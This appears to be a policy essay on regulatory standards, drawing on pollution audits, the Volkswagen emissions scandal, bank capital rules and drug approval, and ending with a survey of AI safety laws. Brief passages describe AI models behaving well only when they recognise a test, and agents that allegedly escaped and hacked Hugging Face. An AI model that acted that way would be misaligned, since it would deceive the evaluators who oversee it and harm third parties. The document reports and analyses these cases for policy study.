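Even so, this is the best evidence in this area against simple, visible rules for inspectors. If a legislature had judged Gujarat's regulator by the number of inspections it completed, it would have praised the programme that did little. This weakens the earlier suggestion, drawn from Halac and Yared's model, that a legislature should judge a lenient regulator by its visible actions. Judging the regulator by the number of serious violations it found might work better, but then a regulator that prevented violations would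 appear to be doing little.

Together, the two experiments suggest using fixed rules for gathering information and discretion for deciding where to inspect. In the first experiment, random rechecks kept the auditors honest, whereas auditors would have adapted to any pattern they could predict. In the second, random visits mostly added to what the regulator was already doing and sent inspectors to plants that didn't need them.

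### European cars and the test they could recognise

Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who invented results, European carmakers could obtain real but uninformative ones. Until 2017, every new car model had to pass a laboratory test in which it followed the same sequence of speeds on rollers for about 20 minutes. Because the sequence never varied, anybody could repeat the test and compare cars fairly, but engineers also knew exactly what to optimise for.

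The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, compared cars' official fuel consumption with their consumption on the road. In 2001, cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the laboratory. By 2015 the gap had reached about 42%, although official figures had improved every year. Much of the gap came from legal practices. Carmakers could send unusually light and carefully prepared cars to the laboratory, and they chose and paid the testing companies, as Gujarat's factories did.

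Diesel cars had a worse problem with nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Between 2000 and 2014, Europe cut the limit for new diesel cars from 500 to 80 milligrams per kilometre. When the ICCT measured 15 modern diesel cars on the road in 2014, they emitted about seven times the new limit on average. Emissions on the road had not fallen nearly as much as the limit.

Volkswagen went beyond exploiting loopholes by fitting its cars with software that detected laboratory tests from signs such as a steering wheel that barely moved. The software switched on the full pollution controls during a test and turned them down on the road. In September 2015 the EPA, the American regulator, announced that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The company later admitted that it had fitted the software to about 11 million cars worldwide.

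Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the problem the year before, in a study for the ICCT that used portable instruments to measure cars' emissions on the road. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars it had sold in America, but Californian officials tested them again and found that they still polluted too much. The company confessed only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models for sale.

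Visible violations put pressure on a regulator but do not force it to act. The European Commission's own research centre found in road tests published in 2011 that diesel cars greatly exceeded emissions limits, yet Europe did little for years. After the scandal, Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. In December 2016 the Commission opened proceedings against Germany, Britain, Spain and Luxembourg for not penalising the company. Evidence of the violations was public on both continents, but the United States was much more willing to punish them.

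Europe began to require road tests for new models in September 2017. Traffic and weather make every drive different, so a road test is harder to repeat but also harder to cheat on. The first version allowed nitrogen oxide emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, partly because portable instruments are less precise. Europe accepted a less exact measurement in return for a tighter standard, but it also kept the laboratory test. Using both is probably the right lesson from Volkswagen, since the laboratory test makes models easy to compare and the road test makes cheating harder.

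Holmstrom and Milgrom's model explains the legal part of the gap well, since carmakers put their effort into the part of driving that is measured. Volkswagen's software is closer to an AI model that behaves well when it recognises a test. But a Volkswagen engineer had to write the software, while an AI model might learn this behaviour in training without anyone at the company intending it. Fines and prison sentences deter engineers from cheating on purpose, but they would do less about a developer that does not know its model is cheating.

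### No satellite for risk

In all of these cases, somebody eventually measured the thing that the standard was meant to control. No instrument can measure the chance that an AI model will help somebody cause mass casualties. An evaluator can rerun a developer's safety tests, as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements, but this would show only whether the developer reported its scores honestly, not whether the scores reflect the actual risk. The European laboratory test would have passed such a check, because an honest engineer repeating it would have got the same good result.

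Observing developers for longer does not solve the problem either. A power plant pollutes every hour, so a regulator can learn a great deal about it from a year of readings. But suppose a developer's models have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. There would be a 90% chance of no catastrophe in ten years, compared with 99% for a developer whose models were ten times safer. After ten years, the two developers would very likely have the same record.

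The comparison is closer for harms that happen often. If a model regularly helps fraudsters write convincing messages, researchers can pose as ordinary customers and count how often it does so, much as the West Virginia team drove cars on ordinary roads. This works only for models that the public can use. A developer can also make its model behave differently for accounts it suspects of testing, as Volkswagen did with its cars during emissions tests, so regulators would need ways to test without the developer's knowledge.

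The Gujarat audit reform is the easiest of these remedies to copy. A central fund could pay AI evaluators, and a second team could recheck a random sample of their work. But Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of auditing firms, while advanced AI has only a few leading developers and few qualified evaluators. Random assignment would do less to keep evaluators independent if the same few firms kept being paired with the same few developers. Duflo and colleagues also think auditors should stay with a client for more than a year when its business takes a long time to learn, as an AI company's would.

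Discretion may be harder to copy than the audits. The Gujarat regulator chose well which plants to inspect because years of visits and readings had given it some idea which ones were dirty. A new AI regulator has no such history, and the danger it most wants to find may never have occurred. Its judgment would at first be less reliable than an experienced pollution inspector's, so it would lose less by following a fixed rule about what to examine. With only a few leading developers, it could also examine all of their most capable models and use its discretion to decide what to look for in each one.

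## Evidence from bank capital rules and drug approval

Nobody can measure the chance that a bank will fail, but bank regulators have tried both kinds of standard. One is detailed and relies on banks' own estimates of their risks, and the other is a crude ratio that anyone can calculate from a bank's accounts. Enough banks failed after 2007 for researchers to compare the two standards.

### What a bank must hold

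Suppose a bank owns loans and bonds worth 1,000. It borrowed 960 of this from depositors and others, and its shareholders put in the remaining 40, which is its capital. If borrowers fail to repay 30, the shareholders take the loss, but if they fail to repay 50, the bank cannot pay everyone back. Governments usually protect depositors when this happens, which tempts banks to take too many risks with too little capital, so regulators require a minimum amount of capital.

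The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets, which is 4% for this bank. The risk-weighted ratio instead divides capital by the sum of assets weighted by risk, so a government bond might count for nothing and a business loan for its full value. The Basel Accord of 1988, the first international agreement on bank capital, had only five weights. Two Bank of England officials, Haldane and Madouros (2012), recall in their speech *The dog and the frisbee* that a banker could work out the ratio under it with pen and paper.

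Critics said five weights were too coarse. A revised accord in 2004 let banks estimate the risk of their loans with their own supervisor-approved models. For a large bank, the number of calculations grew from fewer than ten to several million.

In this example, the bank holds 300 of government bonds with a weight of 0, 300 of mortgages with a weight of 50% and 400 of business loans with a weight of 100%. The regulator requires capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets. If the bank uses its own models, the weights are 20% for mortgages and 60% for business loans.

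| The same bank, with capital of 40 | Risk-weighted assets | Capital required | Risk-weighted ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 550 | 44 | 7.3% | 4% |
| The bank's own models | 300 | 24 | 13.3% | 4% |
| Fixed weights, after the bank swaps its bonds for business loans | 850 | 68 | 4.7% | 4% |

With the same loans, the bank is 4 short of its capital requirement under fixed weights and 16 above it under its own models. Its loans may be safer than the fixed weights imply, but an outsider cannot tell. Optimistic risk estimates do not affect the leverage ratio. But the ratio also stays at 4% when the bank swaps all its bonds for business loans, which makes a large loss much more likely.

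The risk-weighted ratio is therefore the tighter standard if the weights are honest, while compliance with the leverage ratio is easier to observe.

### How a crude minimum can keep banks honest

Blum (2008), in *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction*, modelled a supervisor that sets each bank's capital requirement according to the risk the bank reports. If the supervisor has limited ability to identify or punish dishonest banks, it may also need a leverage ratio to make them report truthfully.

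Shareholders can lose only what they have put in, so a bank with little capital passes most of a large loss on to other people. A minimum leverage ratio makes shareholders bear more of the loss and leaves the bank with more money that the supervisor can take as a penalty.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows both effects. A risky bank with assets of 100 has a one-in-ten chance of losing 8. The rules require it to hold 8 of capital, but they require only 2 from a safe bank. If the risky bank claims to be safe and holds only 2, other people will bear 6 of the loss, which is worth 0.6 to its shareholders on average. At the end of the year the supervisor exposes one lie in five, and the fine can't exceed the capital the bank has left. The fine therefore averages at most 0.36 (20% × 90% × 2), which is less than the 0.6 shareholders gain from the lie.

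Now suppose every bank must hold at least 4. Lying is worth only 0.4, while the average fine rises to 0.72, so the risky bank tells the truth and holds 8. The lowest minimum that achieves this depends on the supervisor:

| Share of lies that the supervisor exposes and punishes | Lowest minimum that keeps the risky bank honest |
|---|---|
| 40% | 2 (no extra minimum needed) |
| 20% | 2.9 |
| 5% | 5.5 |
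| None | 8 |

A supervisor that never punishes any bank has to treat every bank as risky, so safe banks must hold more capital than their risks justify.

Blum's supervisor can commit but has limited ability to catch banks that lie about their risk. In the example, though, a supervisor that exposes 40% of lies and waives half of the fines needs the same minimum capital requirement as one that exposes 20% and waives none, because both end up fining 20% of lies. The minimum is used alongside the risk-based rule and makes that rule work.

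An AI regulator might similarly require every leading developer to adopt certain safeguards, however safe the developer says its models are. This would reduce what a developer gains by understating a danger. Unlike bank capital, it would not increase the penalty the regulator could impose unless the developer also had to set money aside.

### What German banks reported

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses records of individual loans to study the effects of the model-based rules that Germany introduced in 2007. Only the largest banks adopted them, because they required an expensive system for managing risk. Supervisors approved each bank's models one group of loans at a time, and only once they were comfortable with them. For several years, estimated risk therefore determined a bank's capital requirement for some of its loans but not for others.

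This made it possible to compare estimates from two banks that lent to the same company. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, but the estimate affected only one bank's capital requirement. Estimates made in the same year should be about the same on average, but they were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital. For a typical borrower, this reduced the capital that the bank needed by 12.5% to 17.5%.

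The lower estimates also understated the risk. Behn and colleagues calculate that if the rules had used actual default rates, banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. Yet the banks charged higher interest on loans under the new approach, which suggests they knew about the risk. Underreporting was worse where it saved more capital and among banks that were short of capital.

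Bankers do not seem to have simply changed the numbers by hand, because an existing loan's estimated risk hardly changed when it moved to the new approach. For loans made in the year after the reform, the estimates for 2009 fell short of actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than they did for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues think the new incentives made the models themselves less accurate, though they acknowledge other possible explanations. They do not try to weigh the harm against benefits such as extra lending.

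Supervisors had approved all of these models. The researchers could find the error only because thousands of companies borrow money and some default, and there is no comparable record of outcomes for catastrophic risk from AI.

### Which ratio gave the better warning

Haldane and Madouros tested whether each ratio, measured before the financial crisis, predicted which banks would fail. They counted a large bank as failed if it needed government intervention or entered a formal process for winding up or rescuing failing banks.

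| | About 100 banks worldwide with assets over $100 billion | About 8,500 US banks, mostly small |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that failed | 37 | 442 |
| Did the risk-weighted ratio predict failure? | No | Yes |
| Did the leverage ratio predict failure? | Yes | Not reliably |

Among the large banks, those that failed had leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than those that survived, but their risk-weighted ratios were not significantly different. The risk-weighted ratio, which required millions of calculations, was therefore less useful to regulators for identifying the banks that would fail than the leverage ratio, which requires only simple division. Yang, in *Predicting bank failures*, studied 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and also found that the leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios helped predict failure among smaller ones.

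Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations for the reversal among small banks. Risk may be easier to model at a small bank, which would let the detailed ratio work as intended. Or the leverage ratio may have lost its value because American banks already had to meet one, which encouraged them to choose riskier assets.

The second explanation matters more for AI. Many of the large banks outside the United States did not have to meet a leverage ratio before the crisis, so they had no reason to manipulate it. Its success there doesn't show that it would have remained a good indicator if regulators everywhere had started to enforce it.

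Haldane and Madouros also tested in the speech how much data a complicated standard needs. They predicted failures of small American banks with a model that used several indicators of a bank's health. When they fitted the model to only 100 banks, it predicted other banks' failures worse than a rule that gave every bank the same chance of failing. Even with 1,000 banks, it did worse than a single measure of how easily a bank could raise cash. Because there are so few leading AI developers to learn from, a regulator that combined many test results into one complicated risk score would probably be fitting noise.

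### The same rules under different supervisors

Capital ratios are one part of the rating that American supervisors give each bank to judge its overall health. The rating is known as CAMELS, after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. For many banks, state and federal supervisors take turns conducting the examination, every 12 or 18 months. The law fixes the schedule in advance, so neither supervisor is more likely than the other to examine a bank when it is in trouble.

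Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared the ratings that federal and state supervisors gave the same banks under the same rules. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, who raised them more often and so partly undid the federal decisions. The gap appeared in all six rating components and was largest for management, which probably leaves the most room for judgment.

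Banks reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits after a federal examination, and some of these changes began shortly before the federal supervisors were due. States whose supervisors were especially lenient compared with the federal ones had more bank failures, and their banks were less likely to repay government assistance after the crisis.

The reasons for the leniency fit the theory of time inconsistency well. State supervisors were most lenient when the local economy was weak, which is when a crackdown on a local bank hurts most and careful supervision matters most. Some also lacked money and skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of corruption, or of supervisors going easy on banks in the hope of working for them.

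State supervisors disputed this. Their association, CSBS (2018), noted that Washington Mutual was the largest bank allowed to fail and called the treatment of the largest federally chartered banks the clearest example of inconsistent supervision. Agarwal and colleagues begin their paper with Washington Mutual, whose failure a congressional investigation blamed largely on delayed action by its two federal regulators. Their sample covered only state banks with assets under $10 billion, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, so it cannot show that federal supervisors are strict with giant banks. A federal AI regulator's relationship to a leading national company would resemble a state supervisor's relationship to a local bank.

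CSBS also said it could not challenge the study's methods because it did not have the researchers' access to the ratings. Since supervisors keep CAMELS ratings confidential, depositors, investors and voters had no way to find out that one group of supervisors had been systematically more lenient than another for years.

### Lowering a visible standard in public

The leverage ratio is one of the most visible safety standards, so it is a good test of whether visibility makes regulators keep a standard. In November 2025 American regulators lowered the required ratio for the largest banking groups.

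| Minimum leverage ratio | Old rule | New rule, from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole group | 5% | 3%, plus half of a surcharge that depends on the group's importance to the financial system |
| Its banks | 6% to count as "well capitalized" | 3%, plus half of the same surcharge, up to a total of 4% |

Under this rule, a bank with assets of 1,000, like the one in the first example, has to hold at most 40, down from 60. The Federal Reserve staff memo *Final rule to modify the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards* (2025) estimates that requirements for the banks fell by about $219 billion in total. The groups' requirements fell by only $13 billion, because risk-based rules still apply to them. Nearly all of the banks' existing capital therefore has to stay somewhere within the groups.

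The memo mainly argues that a leverage ratio should be a backstop. If it becomes the requirement that limits a bank, it discourages safe, low-profit business, such as trading government bonds, and encourages risky business, because it requires the same capital for both. Critics replied that the change would make the largest banks less safe. The memo concedes that the change lets these banks borrow more, possibly against risks that the risk-based rules do not fully capture.

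The change could be a revision or a retreat. The argument for it would still hold if banks had done everything regulators hoped, because a flat ratio penalises safe assets however well banks behave. That suggests a revision, but regulators could have worked this out when they set the higher requirement. An earlier American Banker opinion piece, *Setting the record straight on why leverage ratio must change*, pointed out that regulators could lower the requirement without asking Congress because they had set it by regulation.

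In Blum's model, too, the leverage ratio is a backstop. It only has to be high enough to make lying unprofitable, and that level is lower than the capital an honest risky bank must hold. Moving the ratio below the risk-based requirement is therefore a mistake only if the new level is too low to deter lying.

Visibility affected how the change happened but did not prevent it. Regulators published a proposal in July, received about 40 comments, explained their reasons and estimated the effect in dollars. They also refused to leave certain assets out of the calculation, so the new ratio is still comparable with the old one. In Germany, by contrast, the effective requirement fell short by tens of billions of euros without any announcement, and researchers needed confidential loan records to discover the shortfall.

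### Medicines approved on an early sign

A company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Since 1992 the FDA has offered a faster route for serious diseases, called accelerated approval, which uses a quick, crude test followed by a better one. The company first shows that the drug affects a surrogate endpoint, an early measurable sign such as a shrinking tumour. It must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or better.

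A surrogate endpoint is an imperfect proxy, which the confirmatory trial is supposed to correct for. However, the regulator has to enforce that trial after the drug is on sale. Suppose a drug earns 100 a year and has an even chance of failing its trial. Each year of delay is worth 50 to the company on average, because a successful trial leaves sales unchanged and a failed one ends them. Once doctors can prescribe the drug, patients also have less reason to join a trial in which they may not receive it.

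Follow-up studies are often late. Companies had promised 85 of them for new drugs approved by any route in 2008. Five years later, they had completed 26 and submitted another 8 for review, according to a count cited in *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024).

The record for cancer drugs is mixed. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 accelerated approvals for cancer from 2013 to 2017. The FDA had converted 29 into regular approvals, 10 had been withdrawn and 7 were still waiting. Only 20 of the 46 had shown in a confirmatory trial that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life, so the FDA converted at least nine without that evidence. The other drugs may still have been useful, since slowing a cancer may matter to patients even if they do not live longer. Over the decade that the study covered, the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6.

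Two well-known cases show why withdrawal is slow. In February 2008 the FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer, but later trials found that it did not help patients live longer. The FDA proposed to withdraw this approval in December 2010, but the manufacturer contested the decision and patients pleaded for the drug at a public hearing, so the withdrawal took until November 2011. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, reached the market in 2011. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the FDA did not remove it until April 2023.

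Makena's result was public for four years before the regulator decided to act on it. A visible first test achieves little if companies expect the regulator to be slow to demand the second test or to act when a drug fails it.

A December 2022 law tried to fix this by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The law also requires companies to report on their progress every six months and gives the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug. If the FDA decides not to require a confirmatory trial, it must publish its reasons.

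The power to require trials to start early is probably the most important change, because the FDA can use it while the company still needs its approval. The duty to publish reasons makes enforcement more observable. But the FDA can still choose not to require an early start, and a trial that has started may take years to finish.

### Where the regulator's power lies

Banks operate continuously, so their supervisors, unlike drug regulators, have no natural point at which to withhold permission and rely instead on a steady flow of information. American regulators see hundreds or thousands of figures from each large banking group every quarter, and government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell. Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest that even this much information does not make supervisors act when the local economy is weak.

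The FDA's power is greatest just before approval. Drug companies also have a lasting reason to stay on good terms with it, since they make more money from new drugs than old ones and will need its approval again. This incentive could be strong for leading AI developers too, because they release new models more often than drug companies release new drugs. However, the FDA's record on follow-up studies suggests that the hope of future approvals does not make companies hurry to finish work on products they already sell.

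### Could an AI regulator work like the FDA?

Several people have proposed something similar for AI. The psychologist Gary Marcus told a congressional hearing in 2023 that the United States should create an "FDA-like regulatory regime" for AI systems used on a large scale. Others have suggested licences for training models, releasing them or running large data centres. Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell think most comparisons with the FDA have been vague metaphors.

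Approval regulation is a system in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a company may go ahead. The testing requirement and the approval decision support each other. The FDA can dictate how companies run their trials because it needs the results for its decision. It usually demands stronger evidence than companies would, so they run more tests than they would choose to.

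This system relies on conditions that AI does not yet meet:

| Condition | Medicines | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can tell what the product is | A specific molecule | A model that others can modify after release |
| Experts know most of what could go wrong | Largely, as with liver damage | Much less |
| The regulator can see the tests | Yes, from trials on registered drugs | Mostly only what developers choose to share |
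| It is hard to develop a product unnoticed | Yes, partly because health insurers check | Depends on whether training still needs huge data centres |

The first condition is a problem for AI models. When thousands of patients take the same drug, their outcomes are all evidence about one product. If companies keep adjusting a model or connecting it to new tools, an incident involving one version is weaker evidence about the next, and the regulator has to decide which changes need new approval.

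An AI model may also be dangerous before its release because somebody could steal it, whereas a failed drug can go unused without hurting anyone. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need permission for large training runs too, which would require the regulator to judge a model that doesn't exist yet.

They think the two greatest obstacles are enforcing the tests and the limits on development and release, and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk from AI. Drug approval, by contrast, relies on large samples and well-defined risks. Tests also tend to cover what people have already imagined. For example, the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008 underestimated the effect of falling house prices.

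Requiring approval before release does have an advantage for a regulator that cannot commit, though this is an inference and not one of Carpenter and Ezell's arguments. If the regulator does nothing, a model that needs approval stays off the market, whereas under a standard enforced after release the developer can carry on. An official who wants to avoid a fight with a leading company then has to sign an approval that others can later criticise.

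Accelerated approval of drugs also suggests how an AI regulator might be lenient. It could still approve a model based on benchmark scores, on condition that the developer completes the harder safety studies afterwards. By then businesses would depend on the model, as patients depended on Avastin, and the developer would gain from every month of delay. An AI regulator should therefore require as much of the harder studies as possible before release. Some dangers appear only in use, so the most important tests may be impossible to finish by then, but the developer could at least have started them and agreed on what result would end the approval.

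Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that AI could meet the conditions for approval regulation. An American law of 1906 let the government remove bad medicines from sale but gave it no veto over new drugs. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof that they work in 1962, after crises and advances in statistics and medicine. Europe, which had weaker standards, moved towards the American ones instead of undercutting them. Regulators could similarly learn what to measure from AI rules that only require registration and reporting. But Carpenter and Ezell warn that regulators may not be able to learn this way about the worst risks from AI, because a catastrophe could create conditions that are hard to escape, so those risks may call for stricter rules from the start.

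## What present AI laws demand and what they let outsiders see

No AI regulator in the United States can block a new model the way the FDA can block a new drug. State laws on advanced AI mostly require developers to write documents and report accidents, and two states passed theirs after dropping proposals to limit the danger itself. The laws differ in which developers they cover, how large the penalties are, and how much outsiders can see of compliance and enforcement.

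### California before and after the veto

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass harm, hire outside auditors every year and keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk. A new state board would have overseen the rules. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) describes the deployment ban, the audits and the board as "politically rejected".

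SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, has none of the three. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out its main duties, which depend on a developer's size. Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. It must also publish a report on each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework, a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and review it every year. Every three months they must send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

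According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a developer meets the reporting duty if it includes the required information in its system card, a document that companies already often release with a model to describe its abilities and tests. The law firm also notes that SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how a company is following its framework.

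SB 53 therefore holds developers mainly to promises they wrote themselves. The attorney general can enforce a precise promise much more easily than a vague one, so the threat of a penalty encourages developers to write vague plans. A developer might still write a detailed plan to impress customers or recruit safety researchers.

Anyone can check whether a company has posted its framework on its website. Only the state sees the incident reports and summaries about internal use. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Private citizens cannot sue, except whistleblowers whose employers retaliate against them.

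### New York's two versions

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. It banned them from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk and imposed publishing and reporting duties. The penalty for breaking these rules was up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

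Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The law adopts California's compute and revenue thresholds, and the penalties are now $1 million and $3 million. The list of duties in the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* contains no ban on deploying risky models. Developers must count the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which closes one gap in thresholds based only on pre-training.

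New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which starts when a developer determines that an incident occurred or learns facts that make this reasonable to believe. If anyone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York has set up more institutions to apply its law than California has. A new office called DIGIT, inside the department that regulates banks and insurers, opened an online portal on 10 November 2026. Large developers must register there by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, and the public can report suspected incidents to the office. Hochul also launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to test advanced systems and help DIGIT review the frameworks. On 17 November the state's attorney general announced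 a unit dedicated to enforcing AI law.

We don't yet know how firmly New York will enforce the law. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a spokesperson declined to explain what the state would do about a company that failed to register. Registration is the simplest duty in the law, and it applies to a handful of well-known companies. If DIGIT publishes the names of registered companies, the public will have an early test of enforcement in January.

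### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, requires much the same documents as California's law and adds yearly independent audits of whether developers comply. This partly addresses the problem in the inspection game, because the law requires an audit every year even if the previous one found nothing.

Gujarat's audits were also compulsory and yearly, but companies chose and paid their own auditors. Illinois could easily repeat this mistake because so few firms can evaluate advanced models.

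California has the opposite arrangement. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405: "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework". Despite the article's title, neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, as Mondaq's account noted. Each state therefore has only part of a working audit system. An Illinois developer could choose an auditor from California's registry, but one that wanted a lenient auditor would have no reason to do so.

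### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires more on paper than the American laws do. Makers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, secure the models against theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

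These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order a developer to reduce a risk and, as a last resort, have a model withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The postponement of the Act's high-risk duties did not affect these powers.

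The Act's duty to mitigate risk is the closest thing in force to the stringent, hard-to-verify standard of the earlier models. A Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, adds some detail. Signatories write a safety framework and a report on each AI model, send both to the Commission's AI Office, and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. But they need to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. The Commission may therefore learn much that outsiders do not, and if it privately accepted a weak safety report, they would have little chance of noticing.

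### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on "super intelligence". It is a "statement of principles" under which the companies will voluntarily maintain "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The accord also covers an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026).

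No law backs the accord, so the government has no penalty to waive. The accord depends on the companies' own commitment, which can weaken, as Anthropic's change to its pause pledge shows. An outsider could check whether a company has appointed an auditor, but could see the auditor's findings only if the company chose to publish them.

### The regimes side by side

| Regime | What triggers it | Main demand | Who can see compliance | Who can see enforcement | Record by late November 2026 |
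|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Reasonable care, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Anyone for redacted safety plans and audit reports, the state for the full versions | Anyone, if a case reached court | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Published documents, incident reports to the state | Anyone for documents, the state for incidents | Anyone, if the attorney general sues | In force; a lawsuit over OpenAI's hacks relies on older laws |
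| New York RAISE, first version | Over $100 million spent on compute | No deployment at unreasonable risk, safety protocol, 72-hour reports | Anyone for the protocol, the state for the rest | Anyone, if a case reached court | Replaced before it took effect |
| New York RAISE, final version | As SB 53 | As SB 53, plus registration and 72-hour reports | As SB 53 | Anyone, if the state sues | Starts January 2027 |
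| Illinois SB 315 | Training of frontier models | Similar to SB 53, plus yearly independent audits | Anyone for documents, auditors for the rest | Untested | Starts January 2027 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | A developer's choice to hire an auditor | Standards and a registry for auditors | Anyone can look for an auditor in the registry | Untested | Signed September 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Over 10^25 operations | Assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents | Mainly the Commission | Anyone, if the Commission announces a penalty | Powers began August 2026 |
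| White House Accord | A company's signature | Internal controls and an outside auditor | The company and its auditor | Nobody, as there is no legal penalty | Signed September 2026 |

In most rows, outsiders can see enforcement only when it happens. If the attorney general receives a report of a serious incident and decides to do nothing, the public sees the same thing as if there had been no incident. Some proposals would give governments, but not outsiders, more information. For example, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators to pass confidential reports between states, which would help a state that knew less than its neighbour.

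The penalties also fell sharply as the American bills changed. Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year and spends $500 million on compute for a model.

| Law | Rule for a first violation | Most this company could pay |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 10% of the cost of training compute, if the violation causes harm or an imminent threat | $50 million |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million |
| RAISE, first version | $10 million | $10 million |
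| RAISE, final version | $1 million | $1 million |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide revenue | $600 million |

This company earns $1 million about every 26 minutes. A state could charge several violations at once, but the penalty alone would rarely outweigh the profit from releasing a model a week early. The American laws therefore rely on companies being embarrassed to break them, which makes it more important that the public learns of violations.

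### The first lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face hack in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

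The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI test its models safely, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. In *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

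This complicates the argument that checkable standards are easier to enforce. SB 53 has a fairly clear threshold for reporting incidents, and California concluded that the hack fell below it. Nuisance law is old and vague, so Bonta could stretch it to cover agents that break into other people's computers.

He also sued although the state had a financial reason to be lenient. AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). So at least one official was willing to act against a company that matters a great deal to his state.

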